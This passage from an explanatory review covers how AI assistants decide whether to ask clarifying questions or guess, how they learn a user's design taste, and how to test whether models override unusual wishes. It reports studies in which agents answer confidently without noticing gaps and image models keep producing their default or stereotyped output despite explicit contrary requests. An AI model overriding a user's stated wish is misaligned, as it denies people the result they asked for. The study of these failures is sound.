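The inequality assumes that the owner notices a poor guess and bothers to correct it, which limits how far it applies to design. Someone who fixates on the first page may change only the heading, and the users in the middle of Castro and colleagues' model knowingly settle for a result that isn't quite what they wanted. A wrong guess leaves these people with a page that never improves.

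Some guesses are also much harder to undo than others. Changing a shade of brown takes one short message, while reorganising a finished site may mean rebuilding most of it, and two thousand cups can't be changed once they are printed. An assistant making the café's site could reasonably guess the brown, but it should ask whether the owner wants one long page or several before building anything.

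## Do today's assistants notice missing information and ask?

An assistant can't decide whether to ask or guess unless it notices that the request left something open. Wen and colleagues tested whether deep research agents notice missing information. These agents plan a series of searches, read what they find and write a long report with citations. The user sees nothing until the report is finished, so a wrong guess at the start can waste the whole run.

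In a study of what people leave out of their queries, three junior researchers used the agent DR Tulu for two weeks on questions from their own work. The agent couldn't hold a conversation, so a researcher who was unhappy with an answer had to reword the query and start again. In 176 of the 203 pairs of first and final queries, the final query included information missing from the first. Of these 176 first queries, 45% lacked some limit on scope, such as a period or a population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference, such as a criterion, a comparison or a format. The researchers shared only cases in which the first answer had disappointed them, so the figures describe only failed queries.

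GPT-5.4 mini then rewrote complete queries from three public sets of research questions. It removed the scope, replaced technical terms with vague ones ("a fungus" for *Duddingtonia flagrans*), removed the preferences, or did all three. The agents DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools answered both versions. Another model classified each response to a rewritten query as *Ask* (the agent asks the user a question), *Assume* (it acknowledges the gap, states an assumption and continues), or *Unaware* (it answers as if nothing were missing). The table gives the range across the three sets of questions.

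| Agent | Removed | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | Preferences | 0% | 11–38% | 62–89% |
| DR Tulu | Everything | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 | Preferences | 0–2% | 9–37% | 62–91% |
| GPT-5.4 | Everything | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi | Preferences | 0% | 4–14% | 86–96% |
| Tongyi | Everything | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

"Unaware" was the most common class in 34 of the 36 combinations of agent, question set and type of removal. Only GPT-5.4 asked with any regularity, mainly when nearly everything had been removed from the query. When only preferences were missing, the agents almost never asked.

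The reports often answered a different question, but they did not look worse, and their citations supported their claims about as well as before. One query concerned a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu's score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. It wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and a reader who didn't know the field might not have noticed the mistake.

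In three of the four conditions, scores fell further when agents stated an assumption than when they showed no sign of noticing a gap. This is not a reason for agents to keep their assumptions to themselves, because harder questions may explain the larger drop. Agents probably state assumptions when a gap is conspicuous, and conspicuous gaps may be the hardest to fill, as Wen and colleagues suggest. Stated assumptions were also much more common in one of the three question sets, so the two groups contain different mixes of questions. A fair test would run each query twice and tell the agent to state its assumptions in only one of the runs. Even then, a score for the finished report would not measure the main benefit of a stated assumption, which is that the reader can see it and correct it.

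Removing preferences lowered scores less than removing scope. On the largest question set, DR Tulu averaged 0.79 with complete queries, 0.69 without preferences, 0.62 without scope and 0.29 with everything removed. Only 27 queries in that set had a preference to remove, so the 0.69 is rough. Wen and colleagues advise users to concentrate on scope and terminology, but their scores mainly reflect which points an answer covers. One of the removed preferences was for a detailed comparison of the strengths and weaknesses of some software plugins, which a scoring rubric can check because it concerns content. A report could still cover every point if it ran to twelve dense pages when the user wanted two plain ones. We therefore learn little from the experiment about how much it matters when an agent misjudges a reader's taste.

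### Noticing without asking

"Unaware" describes what an agent wrote, so a model given that label may still be able to recognise the gap. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 trivia questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each question was ambiguous. But when asked for answers, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The models asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

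The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Most of the models also labelled many clear questions ambiguous, and a model that labels nearly everything ambiguous will catch most of the real cases. The prompt included an instruction to answer, which discourages questions. A reply that names all three actresses also deals with the ambiguity without asking. The models are old too, with the newest from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5.

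People don't always ask either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined dialogues in which one person gave another instructions such as "that but on the other side". The listeners rarely asked what an ambiguous phrase meant. They assumed a meaning and acted on it, and sometimes the misunderstanding became clear later. Language models given the same dialogues sometimes asked for clarification.

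Still, the result suggests that if an assistant can list what a request leaves open when asked, a developer could easily have it make that list before it starts on the coffee-shop page. Whether it should then ask the owner about any item on the list is a separate decision.

### What changes how often agents ask

More recent models ask far more often when they have an easy way to do so. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in office work, code repair and online tool use to create 285 incomplete tasks. Agents could question a simulated user, which was a language model that knew the missing information. It answered questions about that information and otherwise told the agent to use its best judgment.

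How often a model asks for missing information depends on the task. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of the online-tool runs and 81% of the code-repair runs. The rates were 50% and 0%, respectively, for Gemini 3 Flash, and 73% and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A short note about the user also made a large difference. Pu and colleagues added one of three notes to Sonnet 4.5's instructions. The "supervisor" note said that the user was sitting with the agent, waiting to answer questions, and told the agent not to guess. The "standard" note said that the user was busy with other work but available. The "busy executive" note told the agent to make reasonable assumptions about minor details and to interrupt only if going ahead would cause a factual failure.

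| Note | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Standard | 241 | 23.8 points |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |

Gains are measured from the agent's score of 39.3% when it couldn't ask questions. With the executive note, the agent gained about 0.13 points per question. With the supervisor note, it asked 142 more questions but gained only 8.9 more points, or about 0.06 per additional question. When told to ask less, the agent evidently kept many of its more useful questions, as it should according to the theory of when to ask, but it still gave up about a third of the possible gain.

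Vague details can be harder for assistants to handle than missing ones. In a side experiment, Pu and colleagues replaced details with phrases such as "the file" or "an appropriate color". Agents often made confident but wrong assumptions about these phrases, whereas they could notice when a detail had been deleted. A café owner who asks for "a nice warm page" may therefore get fewer questions than one who says nothing about style, even though she has told the assistant little more.

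### When a question comes too late

An answer helps less once the agent has done work that depends on it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly the value falls, using 84 of the incomplete tasks. The agents could not ask questions. Instead, they received a message with the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual number of steps.

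The effect was clearest for online-tool tasks with an unclear goal. Agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on 80% of these tasks when they had the full instructions from the start, and on 40% when they never received the missing part. The success rate was 78% when they learned the goal after 10% of the steps and 50% when they learned it after 30%. Learning it after 70% of the steps gave no benefit. When the agents instead lacked an input, such as which data source to use, they could partly make up for it by exploring. Their success rate was 46% with early information, 36% when the information came at the halfway point, and 33% without it.

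These figures come from 18 combinations of task and model for goals and 28 for inputs, and other tasks gave different results. In code repair, supplying the goal after 90% of the steps still raised success from 46% to 71%. That contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. In the office tasks, which agents usually failed anyway, the timing made no reliable difference to how much knowing the goal helped.

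Gulati and colleagues also let three models ask questions freely in 300 office sessions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Agents that ask this late have probably run into a difficulty first. An assistant building a website needs to know before it starts whether the page should attract passers-by or sell beans by post, but it can ask where the photographs are when it needs them.

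### Questions that people can answer

An assistant that asks more questions doesn't necessarily get more information. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed details from 500 bug reports and had models ask about them before an agent tried to fix the bug. Only about 37% of GPT-5's questions asked for something that was in the complete report but missing from the shortened one. Most of the rest asked for something the complete report didn't contain or something the agent already knew.

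The answerable questions tended to be about things a user could see or copy. Users can answer "Which Python version?" but not "What is the optimal version?" They can paste an error message more easily than explain the order in which hidden parts of a program run.

The researchers used these findings to train a small model, CLARITI, to write better questions. They rewarded it for questions that were answerable, not redundant, different from one another and about the kinds of information most closely linked to successful repairs. In a test on 250 faults, the repair agent succeeded on 22.4% with no questions and 41.6% with the complete reports. GPT-5's questions raised success to 35.6% and CLARITI's to 36.8%, a difference of only three faults. The main result is that CLARITI asked fewer questions, 3.0 per fault compared with GPT-5's 5.1. When the researchers left out the reward for answerability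 in training, success fell to 24.4%, little better than with no questions.

The same approach should work for matters of taste. An assistant could ask a shop owner, "Can you send me a photo of your shop front?", which is like the request for an error message. The owner can answer that without knowing anything about design, but might need such knowledge to answer "What visual language do you want?", which is like the question about the optimal version.

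### Gaps that do not stop the work

Most of these experiments hide a fact, such as a date, a file or an error message, and check whether the agent recovers it. The simulated user always knows the answer, and a failed test shows that the agent guessed wrong. But a café owner who asks for a page design may not know what she wants, and a page in the wrong style still passes every test. So we can't assume that the measured gains carry over to design, or that assistants notice an open question of taste as readily as a missing file.

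One experiment suggests that assistants notice missing information less when it concerns a restriction than when it concerns the goal. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, on 48 computer tasks with unclear or missing information. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks that agents finished was 57.2 percentage points lower than with full instructions. When a restriction was unclear or missing, such as a ban on opening certain files, it was only 2.1 points lower, but the share of runs in which agents followed every restriction fell by 73 points.

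An unstated preference is more like an unstated restriction than an unclear goal, because the assistant can finish the task without knowing it. The researchers estimated that if every agent that asked for clarification had then done as well as it did with full instructions, many unfinished tasks would have been completed, but most violations would have remained. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, assistants asked almost no questions about missing preferences, which fits this pattern.

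In *AM-BENCH*, how often assistants asked questions also varied more between harnesses than between models. A harness is the software that supplies a model's context and runs its tools. The same model may therefore ask the café owner a question in one website builder and start building immediately in another.

The lessons for design are mostly about how to ask. Concrete questions are easier to answer, and getting an answer early can save work. Developers can also change how often a model asks with a sentence or two of instructions.

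### Why training may discourage questions

*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) proposes that chatbots rarely asked for missing information because the people who rated outputs during training usually judged single replies, and a question has little value until the user answers it.

Suppose a rater compares two replies to the coffee-shop request. One is a finished page, and the other asks whether customers mostly sit down or take their coffee away. The rater gives the page 6 out of 10 and the question 3, because the question contains nothing the owner can use yet. If the owner's answer would have led to a page rated 9, asking was the better choice, but the ratings train the reward model to score asking lower. The rater also has to guess what the owner wants, and may not notice if the guess is wrong.

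Herlihy and colleagues classified 600 real queries to chatbots and found that more than 23% lacked critical information. GPT-4 answered most of these directly. Telling it to ask about up to three important factors when a query was unclear improved results in simulated recommendation tasks. GPT-4 could therefore ask useful questions but usually didn't. These results don't show that single-reply ratings were the reason. Testing that would require training one copy of a model on ratings of single replies and another on ratings of whole conversations. Newer models range from never asking to asking in 97% of runs, so if developers still rely on single-reply ratings, those ratings don't affect every model in the same way.

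### Training agents to ask when it helps

A more direct remedy is to reward a question according to what happens after the answer. Even then, a successful result doesn't show that the question helped, because the agent might have done as well without it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, addressed this by running the same conversation more than once. From the same point and with the same hidden user goal, the agent asks a particular question in some runs and carries on as it normally would in others. The value of asking question z at point h is the difference in average score:

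g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

The value of a question is Q − V, where Q is the agent's expected score after asking it and V is its expected score after carrying on, which may include asking questions on its own. Suppose an agent is choosing between two flights. If its runs average 0.9 when it first asks what time the user has to arrive, and 0.6 when it carries on, the question is worth 0.3.

This is the value of information from decision theory, except that it depends on how this particular agent uses the answer. A question has no value if the agent ignores the reply, so the value changes as the agent learns, and the method keeps measuring it during training. A small second model, the controller, learns to predict the value of each possible question. The agent learns from the same runs which questions and actions lead to better results. After training, the controller picks the question with the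 highest predicted value and asks it only if that value is above zero.

The researchers used CLEAT to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Its success rate at planning trips for simulated travellers rose from 26.7% to 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative method. Its accuracy at judging whether instructions were incomplete rose from 65.7% to 84.0%, compared with 77.5% for the best alternative. CLEAT had the highest average in all ten tests, though some leads were under one point. When the researchers stopped updating the controller early in training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points in the six tests they repeated. The trained agent still scored 59.5% on travel without the controller, so it had learned to ask better questions itself.

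The trip-planning test is closer to a test of personal preference than one about a missing file, but its travellers were programs with fixed goals. The method also needs to replay a conversation from the same point, and a person can't forget a question they have already answered. For a website, someone would also have to score the finished pages. If that score came from a general judge of good design, the agent would learn to ask only the questions that help raise that judge's score. And unless the score includes a penalty for each question, the agent will ask even when the expected benefit is close to zero.

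### What Anthropic tells Claude

Developers can also tell a model when to ask. Anthropic places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, at the start of every conversation in its Claude apps, and publishes some of these prompts. In April 2026, the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 gained a section on when to act and when to ask for clarification. *Evolution of Claude's System Prompts*, an AI-generated analysis whose publisher had not checked most of its findings, summarises the section as telling Claude to ask only when it truly can't answer without more information, and to try to resolve ambiguities with its tools first. If a request leaves minor details open, Claude should assume that the person wants a reasonable attempt now. An older rule tells it to avoid asking more than one question per reply in general conversation.

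These prompts are only part of Anthropic's instructions. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off, while other chats use unpublished versions. The developer Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, which are agents that carry out longer tasks, where a wrong guess can waste more work.

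The section on acting resembles the busy-executive note and is sensible wherever a draft is easy to correct. But not knowing a user's taste never makes a request unanswerable, so if Claude followed the rule strictly, it would never ask the café owner about hers, however much she cared. She would get Claude's default style unless she objected or Claude learned what she likes some other way. The instruction to use tools first could help, since her menu, photographs or old website may already show her taste.

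## How can an assistant learn someone's taste without a long questionnaire?

The coffee-shop owner can reveal a good deal about her taste by picking from a few designs, without answering many questions. The assistant can also look at her menu, sign and old website, if she has them, and it may remember what she liked last time.

### Recognising a design is easier than describing one

The owner can choose between two pages just by looking at them, whereas describing a page she would like requires her to imagine it, work out which features matter and find words for them. Choosing also makes her weigh one feature against another, which she can avoid when describing a page. For example, she can ask for a page that is both simple and complete, but a simple page has to leave something out.

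People's descriptions of their preferences can also be wrong. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to have a model draw out people's preferences, a method the researchers called generative active task elicitation, or GATE. In sessions of about five minutes, 388 people described what they wanted, sorted ready-made examples, or responded to GPT-4. GPT-4 asked them open questions or yes-or-no questions, or invented examples for them to judge. It then predicted their judgments of new cases, such as which articles they would read and which email addresses a website should accept.

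Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written descriptions in all three areas tested, though there were too few participants to be sure about one of them. People found answering GPT-4's questions no more demanding than writing descriptions, and often less. For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written descriptions than with no information. That may be noise, but written descriptions can also leave things out. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu.

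People may not have a preference about a design until they see an alternative. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), Kim, Xia and colleagues showed ten people interfaces that Claude had made and asked what they would change. The participants made 332 requests. Of three shown the same pie chart of a party budget, one wanted to click into the slices, another wanted a plain list, and the third wanted no chart. But participants said a polished design discouraged them from thinking about changes. One explained that shadows and rounded corners made it look like a finished product.

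The researchers then built a tool that marks open choices inside the interface, for example with a question mark or a set of alternatives. Twelve people used it for three tasks each and responded to 139 of 330 marks. They said that 63% of the 169 preferences they rated had come to them when they saw the mark. The marks may have helped create some of these preferences, since people often construct preferences while choosing. The study was also small and did not compare the tool with a version without marks.

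People also valued options they didn't use. On a five-point scale for welcomeness, they rated the marks they ignored 3.97 and the marks they acted on 3.98. Some said seeing an alternative confirmed that they liked what they already had. An assistant that counts only changes would wrongly conclude that such an alternative was useless.

### Four directions before building

Anthropic's suggested prompt makes use of this by having the model propose four visual directions and build only the one the user picks. Anthropic recommends it to developers who used to get varied designs by raising the model's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of each next word more random. Raising the temperature changes the code as well as the style, whereas listing directions separates the choice of style from the code. It also takes little computation, because the model writes four lines instead of four websites.

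However, those lines contain colour codes and typeface names. A designer can picture a near-black background with square lettering from such a line, but a café owner probably can't, so she loses the advantage of recognition. Four small samples, each showing the shop's name in the proposed typeface and colours, would be easier to judge. The assistant should also let her reject all four. Otherwise she will pick the least bad one, and the assistant will assume she likes it.

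Professional designers who use Anthropic's Claude Design may want more options. Parrott (2026), in *How the product designer who built Claude Design uses it to explore*, recommends asking for ten, expecting most to be poor, then asking for new versions that combine the best parts of two. Parrott also suggests starting with wireframes, which are plain outlines of a page, when the look doesn't matter yet. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study likewise found rough sketches easier to question than finished screens. The café owner could use outlines to choose between one long page and several short ones, and pick colours afterwards.

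### What a choice reveals

To learn from the owner's choice, the assistant needs a rule that connects what she likes with what she picks. The Bradley–Terry rule, which also underlies many rankings of AI models, gives the probability that she picks page A over page B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(u_B − u_A))

where u_A and u_B are how much she likes each page. If she likes them equally, she picks A half the time. If A is worth 2 more to her, she picks it 88% of the time. The rule allows for some choices that go against her taste, perhaps because she was in a hurry or one page had a better photograph.

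Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that she likes a cold monochrome look, such as the silver-grey and near-black design in Anthropic's sample request. It shows her a cold page beside a warm one. If she likes the cold look, that page is worth 2 more to her than the warm one, and if she doesn't, it is worth 2 less. She would then pick it 88% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. If she picks the cold page, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that she likes the look:

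(0.2 × 0.88) / (0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8 × 0.12) ≈ 65%

If she picks a cold page again from another pair, the probability rises to 93%. If she had picked the warm page the first time, it would have fallen to about 3%.

Two clicks can therefore overturn a fairly confident guess, but the result depends on the assumed difference of 2. If people who don't like the cold look are indifferent to it, they will pick it half the time, and the probability rises only to 31% after one choice and 44% after two. The calculation also assumes that the two choices are independent, but if both cold pages had the same beautiful photograph of a cup, the second choice would add little. A pick from four directions can provide more information than a pick from two. With the original difference of 2, and if the three other directions appeal to her equally, the probability is about 80% after a single choice.

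Real designs differ in many ways at once. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Bradley–Terry rule to estimate how much a person cares about each of several qualities. The method scores every pair of outputs on all the qualities, then finds the weights that best explain the person's choices and estimates how uncertain those weights are. It then blends specialised models in proportion to the weights. The blend beat an equal mixture in 92% of decided comparisons for summaries of X-ray reports, 77% for image captions and 64% for short stories. These results used 100 choices from each simulated user, which is more than most café owners would make.

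Their mathematics also shows that choices give no direct information about qualities that are the same in every option. If all four directions have serif headings, the assistant can't tell from the owner's pick whether she likes serifs. And if she picks the only cold page, which is also the only one with a large photograph, the assistant can't tell which of the two qualities she liked. It could vary them separately in the next pair or ask her what she liked about the page.

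### Learning from people who choose alike

An assistant can learn more from a few choices if it knows how other people chose. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, reuse the comparisons of app screens that 20 people made for *DesignPref*. A new user compares eight of the same pairs, which takes two or three minutes. At first the system gives all 20 earlier people equal weight. After each choice, it gives more weight to those who would probably have chosen the same, then shows the pair that should best narrow down whom the user resembles. To judge a new screen, it finds similar-looking screens and takes a weighted vote of the earlier people's opinions of them.

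Twelve new users made the eight choices and also described their tastes in writing. For each of 20 app screens, GPT-5.2 used the description to make 16 versions. Then either GPT-5.2 reread the description and picked one version, or the preference model picked one based on the eight choices. In blind comparisons across all conditions, users preferred the preference model's picks 60.4% of the time, GPT-5.2's picks 50.9% of the time, and screens made with no information about the user 41.3% of the time. Some people who said they liked minimal screens chose denser ones when the extra information made browsing easier.

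Another of the researchers' tests gives reason to doubt that eight choices reveal more about someone's taste than a written description does. When they left out each of the original 20 people in turn and predicted that person's choices, the system was right 61.1% of the time before seeing any of them and 62.1% after seeing eight. Nearly all of its accuracy came from modeling what people in general liked. The study with new users didn't include a version that skipped the eight choices, so the preference model may have won mainly because it judged screens better than GPT-5.2 did.

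### When the system chooses for the user

An assistant can also generate several directions without showing them to anyone. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (Zhang, Bui et al., 2026) describes a system at Google Labs that proposes three design directions for each request, labelled Safe, Premium and Experimental, and then picks one itself. Each direction specifies a main colour, light or dark mode, typefaces and corner roundness, and includes the model's estimate of how typical the design is. A similar step proposes descriptions of the pictures. The method builds on *Verbalized Sampling*, which attributes repetitive output partly to raters' preference for typical responses.

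The system picks direction k with probability

q_k = p_k^(1/τ) / Σ p_i^(1/τ)

where p_k is the typicality estimate, rescaled so that the three add up to 1, and τ is a temperature that applies only to this choice. Suppose the estimates are 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. At τ = 1, the system picks the directions 65%, 25% and 10% of the time. At τ = 2, it takes the square root of each estimate and rescales, which gives about 50%, 31% and 19%. A power below 1 evens out the odds, whereas preference training sharpens them.

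In repeated runs of 83 short requests, the average number of options used rose from 1.00 without sampling to 2.87 at a temperature of 2. These figures count the labels rather than visibly different designs, but the average similarity between screenshots also fell, from 0.68 to 0.54. A language model that compared the results slightly preferred the sampled designs at this temperature, but preferred the ordinary ones at the other four temperatures tested.

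Google Labs then ran the system on its live platform for nearly two months, sampling themes at a temperature of 1.5 and pictures at 2. It randomly assigned a tenth of users to sampling and another tenth to the ordinary system. The two groups created 3.39 million tasks in total.

| | Ordinary | Sampling | Relative change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with corrections | 37.91% | 38.05% | +0.4% (−2.0 to +2.7) |
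| Thumbs-down per 1,000 screens | 0.197 | 0.168 | −14.6% (−32.8 to +3.5) |
| Daily active users, summed | 247,399 | 244,249 | −1.3% (−2.5 to −0.1) |
| Tasks finished within 100 seconds | 71.71% | 70.80% | −1.3% (−2.2 to −0.3) |

Users asked for corrections about equally often with both systems, according to a model that labelled 87,416 conversations. The fall in thumbs-down ratings is uncertain because the two groups together gave fewer than 800 on more than four million screens. The fall in daily users is small, and the researchers looked at many measures without adjusting for their number, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, slower results could explain it just as well as unwelcome designs.

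Users never saw the three directions, so the experiment tested variety but not fit. If the café owner would have loved Premium and the system draws Experimental, she gets an unusual page she didn't want. A random draw will suit some users better than the default and others worse, so there was little reason to expect fewer corrections. To test whether options improve fit, Google Labs could show users the same three directions and build the one they pick.

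### Reading what the user already has

Someone who has run a café for years has already made many design decisions that an assistant can learn from. Anthropic's *Set up your design system in Claude Design* explains how Claude extracts a design system from material the user supplies, such as a slide deck, a logo, screenshots or the code of an existing website. The design system is a reusable record of colours, typefaces, layouts and components such as buttons. One source is enough to start, and later designs begin with the user's style rather than Claude's default.

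Anthropic advises users to include finished work, because a complete page reveals more about the feel of a brand than a palette does. A palette might show that the café uses green, but not whether green covers the whole shopfront or only a thin line on the menu. Users then ask for a test page to check the result, so they again judge a design by looking at it instead of describing it. Parrott reports that Claude Design can recreate an app's existing screens quite closely after a few tries if it has access to the code. Neither source gives measurements, so we don't know how often users are satisfied with the extracted style.

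Existing material shows what the owner has, which may not be what she wants now. She may want a new website because she is tired of the old one. The printer may have picked the typeface on her menu. If an assistant made her old site, its cream background may just be that model's default, which the next assistant could mistake for her brand. A quick question such as "Your cups and shopfront are green. Should the website match?" would settle the matter.

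Her edits are also evidence. If she changes a terracotta button to green, the assistant can treat this as a choice of green over terracotta and update its estimate by the Bradley–Terry rule. It should be more careful about features she leaves alone, because Kim and colleagues identified eleven changes that their participants wanted but never asked for. One participant thought that three tabs could be merged but felt too lazy to do it.

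In a company, one person can set up a design system for everyone. Anthropic lets organisations on its team plans publish a design system that Claude applies to all members' work. Claude then follows the organisation's taste, and an employee's own preferences matter only where the system leaves something open.

### What is worth remembering

An assistant that remembers the owner doesn't have to relearn her taste for every task, but some tastes carry over better than others. Peng and colleagues tested this using the reasons 13 participants gave for their choices. They repeatedly split the requests into two halves and checked whether the same person gave similar reasons in both. The correlation was 0.92 for whether people preferred readability or visual polish and 0.84 for simple or complete screens, but only 0.53 for light or dark colours. Each figure is based on only the seven to 13 people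 who gave enough explanations. Still, if the owner likes simple pages, she probably wants a simple booking form too, but liking one dark page may not mean she wants the next design to be dark.

Knowing who someone is helps an assistant less than one might expect. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 requests from the logs of a large Chinese assistant and attached a short profile to each, covering the user's age group, region, schooling, stage of life, device type, use of AI and habit of rating replies. Seven models answered each request with and without the profile. A reward model trained on real users' preferences then compared the answers, taking the profile into account.

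Answers written without the profile won 54.8% of comparisons. Answers that used the profile won 50.2%, or about half, when there had been no earlier conversation, and 41.2% when there had been one. A few messages probably reveal what this user wants more reliably than her age and region do.

Results varied widely between users. Answers that used the profile won about 62% of comparisons for people who tended to give critical or expressive ratings, but less than 40% for the roughly two-thirds of the sample who rarely or never rated replies. Only GPT-5.5 did better with profiles for every group. Most of the other models gave shorter answers when they had a profile, and the more a model shortened its answers, the worse they did. These models seem to have changed their general style instead of adapting the content to the person.

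Profiles were more useful for judging answers than for writing them. Hong and colleagues also had 19 models predict which of two answers a real user had preferred. When the preference depended on style, the profile made all 19 more accurate, by an average of 10.7 percentage points. This suggests that an assistant should use what it knows about a person to choose among several drafts, as Peng and colleagues did, and not just add it to the instructions for writing one.

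### Irrelevant, overconfident and outdated memories

Assistants that remember preferences tend to overuse them. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that assistants that store facts about their users retrieved memories even when they were irrelevant to the question, and then gave them too much attention. Their answers were also less varied than answers written without memory. If the owner once asked for a page with a picture of her dog, such an assistant might add dogs to unrelated documents, such as her allergy notice.

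Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, studied what should happen when a remembered preference may no longer hold. They distinguish preferences that are established, uncertain or revised. If the owner has said that she likes dark pages, that preference is established until something casts doubt on it. It becomes uncertain if she mentions enjoying some bright cafés on holiday, and revised if she then says she no longer likes dark designs.

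People read 500 such dialogues in five languages and chose the reply they liked best. When a preference was uncertain, their choices were split fairly evenly among replies that asked a new question, checked whether the preference still held, or offered alternatives. When the user had revised a preference, many also liked a reply that acknowledged the change. Eight models then wrote their own replies to similar dialogues.

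| State of the preference | People chose a reply that acted on it | Models mainly acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.4% | 83% |
| Uncertain | 8.5% | 59% |
| Revised | 6.2% | 52% |

When shown four possible replies, two of them suitable, the models picked a suitable one 85% of the time. When told which approach to use, they carried it out correctly in 95% of cases. But they failed to choose the right approach themselves. General instructions about when to ask or check didn't solve this, because they tended to make models more cautious even when the preference was established. Training helped more. In a test with four small models, rewarding them for matching the approaches people preferred raised the share of suitable replies to 65.5%, from 55.5% with ordinary fine-tuning.

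The models' most common mistake depended on the state of the preference. They pushed established preferences too far, carried on without asking when preferences were uncertain, and acted on the old preference when it had been revised. Language models wrote the dialogues and judged most of the replies, and the dialogues covered everyday topics such as food and travel. Outdated preferences may be harder to detect in design, since an owner who has tired of dark pages may never say so.

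### Guesses from group membership

When an assistant knows nothing about a user's taste, it may guess from her age, country or education. The models that gave a Japanese website a sparse, minimalist layout did this and got it wrong. Even an accurate generalisation is a weak guide to one person. Suppose 60% of younger café owners want a dark page and 60% of older ones want a light page. Guessing from age is then right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. The other 40% of owners differ from most of their age group, and they will get the wrong page every time an assistant guesses this way.

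A single choice is much better evidence than age. Under the Bradley–Terry rule with a difference of 2, the probability that a younger owner likes dark pages rises from 60% to 92% if she picks a dark page over a light one, and falls to 17% if she picks the light one. Peng and colleagues also predict a person's taste from other people's, but they look for people who make the same choices and ignore age and nationality.

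Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the traits in their profiles are rough proxies that may carry demographic or economic bias. When they tested their reward model, reversing a user's recorded expertise changed its judgments of style considerably, while changing the user's region made almost no difference. Expertise affects how much explanation someone needs, so it makes more sense for an assistant to consider expertise than region. But inferring expertise from schooling or an expensive phone is still stereotyping.

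Remembering a person also creates a privacy risk. Li and colleagues warn that a little information about someone can sometimes predict much more. For example, a liking for very large type might suggest poor eyesight. To build user profiles, Hong and colleagues inferred people's schooling and stage of life from their conversations. Those users had opted in, and the researchers sorted the traits into broad categories and had a local model rewrite the messages to remove identifying details. But someone who asks an ordinary assistant for a menu may not expect it to draw such conclusions.

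A note that the café's owner likes simple layouts and green accents would help the assistant design the café's next page more than her age or education would. The note also reveals less about her, and she can read it and correct it when her taste changes.

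## How can we test whether a model overrides unusual wishes?

An assistant that knows what the coffee-shop owner likes may still give her something else. Suppose she asks for lime-green typewriter lettering on black and gets serif headings on cream. A model *overrides* a wish when it produces its default even though the user said they wanted something else, or the model could have learned that they did from the material it had or by asking a reasonable question.

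A café owner who wants a black-and-green page and gets a cream one can't tell whether the model overrode her wish, lacked the skill to carry it out, or lacked the information to infer it. A test needs controls for the last two explanations. To check skill, a tester can request the same look where it would be normal, such as for a hacker conference. If the model makes that page well but still gives the café a cream one, lack of skill isn't the reason. To check for missing information, the tester can repeat the café request with the wish written out in full. If the page is still cream, missing information isn't the reason either.

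The ability control matters because a model that can't do something often falls back on its default. *Exploring the AI Obedience* (2026) describes image models that ignore exact numerical proportions and produce their usual symmetrical layouts. These models may be overriding the request, or they may be bad at measuring. A result can also miss the wish without following the default. If the owner gets a purple page, the model has made a mistake but hasn't overridden her in this sense. The tester should therefore record which look appeared, not just whether the request succeeded.

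*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies most of this reasoning to image models, although it studies social stereotypes instead of style. It has three prompts for each of 1,831 scenes. One leaves an attribute open, one asks for the stereotypical attribute, and one asks for the opposite. For example, Qwen-Image drew a man when the prompt mentioned "a mover", and still drew a man in every sampled image when the prompt asked for a woman.

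The researchers made three images from each prompt. In some scenes Qwen-Image had a strong default, with all three images from the open prompt showing the stereotype. In those scenes it followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. Of the images for the opposite request, 31% showed the stereotype anyway and about 15% showed neither. The gap disappeared in scenes where none of the open images showed the stereotype. Both requests succeeded about 38% of the time in those scenes, and only 2.8% of the images for the opposite request showed the stereotype.

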